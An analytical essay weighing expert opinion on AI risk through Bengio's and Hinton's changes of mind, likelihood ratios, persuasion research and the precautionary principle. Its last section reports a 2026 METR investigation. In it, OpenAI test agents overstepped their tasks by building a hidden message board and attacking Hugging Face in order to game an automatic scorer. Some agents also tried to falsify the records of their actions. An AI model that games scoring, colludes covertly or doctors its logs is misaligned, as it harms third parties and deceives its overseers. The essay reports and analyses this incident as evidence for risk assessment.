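In 2023 Bengio changed his mind about the danger of AI, and he later said that bias had shaped his earlier view. The change of mind and the confession are separate pieces of evidence, because either could have happened without the other. Hinton changed his mind but has not confessed to bias. A researcher could also admit that his optimism is partly wishful, examine it again and decide that it is right anyway. Bengio's change of mind is evidence about AI, while his confession is mainly evidence about how much people should have trusted him before.

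### The value of a dismissal

Bengio wants his Scientist AI to treat a claim that the Earth is flat as something to explain, and a reader can treat an expert's claim that AI is safe in the same way. The expert may have made the claim because AI is safe, or may be someone who would have made it anyway. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, one below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference.

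Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that catastrophic risk from AI is serious enough to need urgent action. She then hears an unbiased expert dismiss it. Suppose this expert had a 30% chance of dismissing the risk if it is serious and a 90% chance if it isn't. In 100 such cases, the risk would be serious in 20, and the expert would dismiss it in 6 of those. He would also dismiss it in 72 of the other 80. Of his 78 dismissals, 6 would be mistaken, so her estimate should fall from 20% to about 8%.

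The table gives this calculation and three others. The probabilities are invented to show how the reasoning works, and nobody has measured them for any real researcher.

| What the expert does | Chance if the risk is serious | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the risk, without bias | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 8% |
| Dismisses the risk, with a bias towards calm | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 17% |
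| Becomes worried, against his own interest | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 60% |
| Becomes worried, with some motive to do so | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 37% |

If the reader thought the expert was unbiased and then learns that he was biased, she should raise her estimate from 8% to 17%, most of the way back to the 20% she started with. She has no reason to go above 20%, because even this biased expert is slightly more likely to dismiss a risk when it isn't serious than when it is. If he would have dismissed it whatever the facts, the ratio would be 1 and she would end at exactly 20%. Finding that a silent smoke alarm has a dead battery is no reason to think the house is on fire. Someone who concludes from Bengio's confession that AI must be dangerous is making that mistake.

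She also has to decide how much to believe the confession, since people are often wrong about their own motives. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert was biased, she can average the first two rows, which gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.925. Her estimate is then about 13%.

Bengio's confession should change most people's estimates by less than this. He withdrew his dismissal in 2023, so anyone who stopped relying on it then had nothing to correct when he called it motivated reasoning in 2026. The confession also fits only part of what he used to say. The second row suits his assurance that nobody needed to hurry, but his forecast that human-level AI was far off looks like honest error, which suits the first row better. His confession is therefore mostly useful for judging other researchers who still give that assurance, and only as far as they resemble him.

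### The value of a change of mind

An expert's change of mind is much stronger evidence when he would rather have avoided the conclusion. In the table's third row, he has a 30% chance of becoming worried if the risk is serious and only a 5% chance if it isn't. If the reader starts with a 20% estimate that the risk is serious, then in 100 cases he would become worried correctly in 6 and mistakenly in 4, so her estimate rises to 60%. She shouldn't first lower the 20% because he once dismissed the risk, since these probabilities already assume he used to be unworried.

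The result depends heavily on the 5% chance that an expert would become worried about a risk that wasn't serious. At 10%, the estimate would rise only to 43%. For 2023, 5% is probably too low, because ChatGPT surprised nearly everyone who worked on AI, and a surprising machine may alarm people whether or not its successors will be dangerous. Much of what Bengio learned that winter was also about timing, so his change of mind is good evidence that human-level AI may be near but weaker evidence that people will fail to control it.

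In the fourth row, the expert has something to gain from worrying, perhaps attention or a new cause. That makes him more likely to become worried in either case, so his conversion raises the estimate only to 37%. Bengio had little to gain from becoming alarmed, so the third row fits his original change of mind fairly well. He has had more to gain from staying alarmed since then, so the fact that he is still worried in 2026 adds less.

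### Two converts and one chatbot

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for Bengio's and Hinton's changes of mind is correct only if neither man influenced the other and nothing besides the truth about the risk led both to the same conclusion. If each ratio is 6, the product is 36, which would raise a probability of 20% to 90%.

Bengio says he and Hinton reached their conclusions without talking to each other, which may be true of the first months of 2023. By early May, when Hinton was explaining in public why he had left Google, Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, in a report carried by Courthouse News. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton had changed his mind about how human and digital intelligence compare. Three months later, Bengio's essay used Hinton's argument about the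 advantages of digital machines and credited it to him, so their agreement on that argument shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

Even if Bengio and Hinton didn't influence each other, they had seen the same chatbots. When two people read the same thermometer, the second reading can catch the first person's mistake but not a fault in the thermometer. Suppose that, once Bengio had become worried, Hinton had a 70% chance of becoming worried too if the risk is serious, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Hinton's change of mind is then 1.4 times as likely if the risk is serious, so it raises the estimated probability of serious risk from 60% to 68%, well short of 90%.

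The reader has probably used a chatbot herself. If she arrived at her 20% after seeing what ChatGPT could do, she has already taken into account part of the evidence that changed both men's minds. Their judgment of what that evidence means is still useful, because they understand how such systems work.

### Experts who looked again and stayed calm

If an expert's conversion is evidence of danger, then an expert who reconsiders and stays calm must be evidence of safety. By the figures in the third row, an expert who reconsiders has a 70% chance of staying calm if the risk is serious and a 95% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 0.74. About six experts who independently reconsidered and stayed calm would cancel out one convert.

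Newspapers report experts who become worried, but seldom those who reconsider and don't. Suppose 20 experts reconsider independently and only those who become worried make the news. Even if the risk isn't serious and each expert has only a 5% chance of becoming worried, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A reader who hears only that some expert has become worried should therefore raise the probability that the risk is serious from 20% to 28%, not to 60%.

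This correction matters less for Bengio's change of mind than for his confession. He was one of three laureates whose views are public, and two of them became worried while one didn't. But nobody knows how many researchers have examined their own lack of worry and remained unworried.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best record of people who examined the arguments at length and kept their views. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The two groups worked together to find out why they disagreed, and neither moved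 far towards the other.

Most of the sceptics had no career in AI to protect, so Bengio's explanation of his own calm doesn't fit them well. Their scepticism therefore deserves closer to the weight of an unbiased opinion. But they knew less about AI than the specialists did, and they were probably among the hardest people to persuade, because the institute had recruited people who disagreed strongly.

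People can also become less worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of audience members who knew little about the subject raised their estimates after the discussion at Harvard, and none lowered theirs. The self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. The authors suggest that the experts were better able to follow a question raised on stage about whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. An audience at one event can't show what experts generally do, but others learn less from a newcomer who becomes worried after one evening than from an expert who becomes worried after years of knowing the arguments.

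### Whether audiences give converts extra credit

A statement that the speaker loses something by making is called a costly signal, and the table's third row treats Bengio's change of mind as one. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) tested whether audiences respond to converts because their statements are costly signals. They showed each of 727 American adults one of three videos of Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who had helped lead the movement against genetically modified crops and later came to support them.

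In the first video, Lynas only argued for the crops, saying for example that they need less insecticide and benefit farmers in poor countries. In the second, he listed his former beliefs, called them myths, and made the same case. In the third, which was about twice as long, he also explained that he had noticed he was defending science on climate change while rejecting it on crops, and that this led him to read the research.

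Viewers of the second and third videos rated the arguments 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than viewers of the first did, and people who thought the arguments stronger also thought better of the crops. But those two videos made Lynas seem hardly any more credible. His account of how he had changed his mind made no further difference to how strong his arguments seemed. Lyons and colleagues concluded that conversion stories persuade by making people pay closer attention to the arguments. But two studies from the 1970s had found that audiences favour converts. In one, people who heard a message against alcohol thought better of a reformed alcoholic than of a lifelong teetotaller.

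The results of the 2019 experiment could have other explanations. More than half of those who saw the first video also said that Lynas had changed his mind, so the groups differed less than the design intended. The conversion videos also answered common objections, which makes a case look stronger whoever presents it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a fourth video in which someone who had always supported the crops answered the same objections. Participants also gave their opinion of the crops before rating the arguments, and some may have rated the arguments highly because they already liked the conclusion.

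The result may not apply to Bengio, because few participants knew or cared much about modified crops, and Lynas had moved from alarm to reassurance while Bengio moved the other way. If it does apply, Bengio's story mainly helps him by getting people to listen to his reasons, which is good for listeners who can judge those reasons. Listeners who can't should give some weight to what he lost by changing his mind, and this experiment suggests they may give it too little.

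### Caution in science and caution in decisions

In his 2023 essay, Bengio advised both sides to take account of every view consistent with facts and logic, including views they reject. He compared the debate to machine learning, where several models can fit the same data equally well but disagree sharply about cases unlike any in the data, so it is unwise to pick one and trust it completely. By this standard, people who are certain of doom and people who dismiss it as science fiction are both too confident in a single view.

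In his FAQ, he describes one way to follow this advice. Since nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, one can average the expected harm over a range of probabilities, such as the answers to a poll of experts from several fields. If half of the experts say 20% and half say 0.12%, as in the forecasting study, the average is about 10%, which is half the worried group's figure but still far above the sceptics'. This is reasonable for someone who has no idea which group is right, though it gives the sceptics no credit for their better forecasting records. A larger poll wouldn't necessarily help, because *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that experts differed most over how likely the worst outcomes are, and there are no comparable historical cases against which to check their estimates.

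Bengio also separates caution in science from caution in decisions, a distinction he credits to Allan Dafoe, who studies how to govern AI. His example is the disagreement between Fermi and Szilard over the chain reaction. Szilard describes it in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. Early in 1939, Szilard learned that uranium atoms split, and he thought the splitting might release neutrons, which could split more atoms and make a bomb possible. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Fermi to keep this secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered, "Nuts!"

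They went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said 10%. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard doesn't report that anyone disputed the figure. They disagreed about what to do, and Szilard's kind of caution suited that decision because the alternative was to hand the idea to Nazi Germany.

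On March 3, Szilard and a colleague settled the scientific question by detecting the neutrons in one afternoon. Szilard still wanted to withhold the results, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to follow the majority. Then Frédéric Joliot's group in France published its own findings, and Fermi saw no further point in secrecy. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, says that self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused to cooperate. Withholding results required little sacrifice, but it worked only if everyone who could publish them cooperated.

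Bengio doesn't mention that Szilard then asked the US Navy for money to speed up the experiments, and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed to warn President Roosevelt. The belief that had made Szilard want secrecy now made him want faster research, because Germany might build a bomb first. People who think a rival country will build dangerous AI can reason the same way, so people who agree to treat the danger as real may still disagree about which precaution to take.

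### Whether any disagreement justifies precaution

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, 1% or 90%, and that some respected people are very worried while others think all will be well. In that situation, he said, people should apply the precautionary principle and act with care. An obvious objection is that almost any technology has at least one respected critic, so if disagreement were enough to justify precaution, one critic could justify it for almost any technology just by continuing to disagree.

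The writer Cory Doctorow, who appeared on a panel with Bengio in Montreal in April 2026, makes a related objection in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). He asks how anyone who bets on superhuman AI would know they had lost. By his count, people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build it, and whenever it fails to arrive they can say it needs more money. That money went into building AI, so it isn't the cost of Bengio's precautions. But Doctorow's question applies to Bengio too, because Bengio no longer gives a date or a probability.

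Szilard shows that a cautious person can change his mind because of evidence. In December 1938, after years of looking for an element that would sustain a chain reaction, he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea. Weeks later he heard that uranium had been split, and he cancelled the letter. Bengio could say in advance what would make him less worried, such as several years in which AI agents far more capable than today's had every opportunity to escape their developers' control and never tried.

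Bengio's own averaging rule partly answers the complaint about the lone critic. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, according to Field. In a poll of 1,000 experts, one such answer raises the average by about a tenth of a percentage point. It would take many worried experts to raise it much, and the field of AI does have many of them. Bengio also took a better position in 2024 than the one he gave on the podcast. He wrote that such polls shouldn't decide policy alone, that he trusts them about as much as economists' long-range forecasts, and that the arguments behind them need weighing too.

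People who defend the precautionary principle usually limit it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness (2026)* describes two limits in the debate over whether AI systems might suffer. The principle applies only when the probability is high enough, and it requires only measures that impose a fairly small burden. But a minimum probability is no use when nobody can tell whether the true figure is above or below it. Estimates of AI catastrophe have the same problem, since 20% would exceed almost any minimum and 0.12% might not. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, which maps the arguments over AI risk, records some sceptics' view that putting any probability on doom is invalid. Yet someone who declines to give a number and takes no precautions is acting as if the probability were small.

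The limit on how much to ask of people is easier to apply. On the podcast, Bengio mostly asked for more safety research and legal incentives for companies to be careful, which could be worth having even if catastrophe is fairly unlikely. He and Doctorow both favour AI or other digital systems that countries build together and anyone can inspect, though Doctorow's aim is to reduce the power of American technology companies. When Bengio asks researchers to give up their jobs, he is asking for much more and needs a stronger case than expert disagreement.

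Precautions can also increase other dangers. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that Pascal's argument fails partly because there are many possible gods, and pleasing one may anger another. Slowing AI down might similarly leave people more exposed to dangers that AI could help prevent. For this reason Wiblin told Bengio that he would probably accept a risk of about 1% from AI, far more than Bengio's target for deceptive behaviour. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)* argues that the precautionary principle could apply to AI, because international law developed it for threats on which the science is still unsettled. The principle may well oblige governments to act, but they would still have to compare the dangers on each side before choosing how.

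### Evidence from OpenAI's agents

At the end of the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Bengio what he would say to someone who still thinks as he did in 2019. Bengio said that such a person should set aside old beliefs about intelligence and read the experiments of the past couple of years. He didn't offer his own story. Since the interview, one incident has provided more evidence than most experiments.

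In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. But some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and while looking for ways to cheat they found a shared store of software packages, which one agent turned into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

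Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. Some ran experiments that risked their own scores to get information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places, though only on a small scale.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and looked at about a week of activity. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. A reader still has to trust METR, but trusting its account of events that left records is easier than trusting someone's forecast.

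These events are evidence of serious risk only to the extent that worried researchers had more reason to expect them than unworried ones did. The worried researchers did have some extra reason. The argument that David Krueger sent Bengio more than a decade ago applies to any machine with a task to finish, and these agents got around obstacles that people had put in their way in order to get a passing score. LeCun could reply that the agents showed no desire to survive or dominate, and that engineers can fix a badly isolated test. The incident also did not amount to a loss of control.

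A reader no longer needs to take Bengio's or LeCun's word on whether AI agents will pursue goals that nobody gave them and try to hide it. She still needs expert judgment on whether people could stop much more capable agents. If Bengio cites the Hugging Face attack when he gives his judgment, she should avoid counting the attack twice, once as evidence in itself and again through his opinion.
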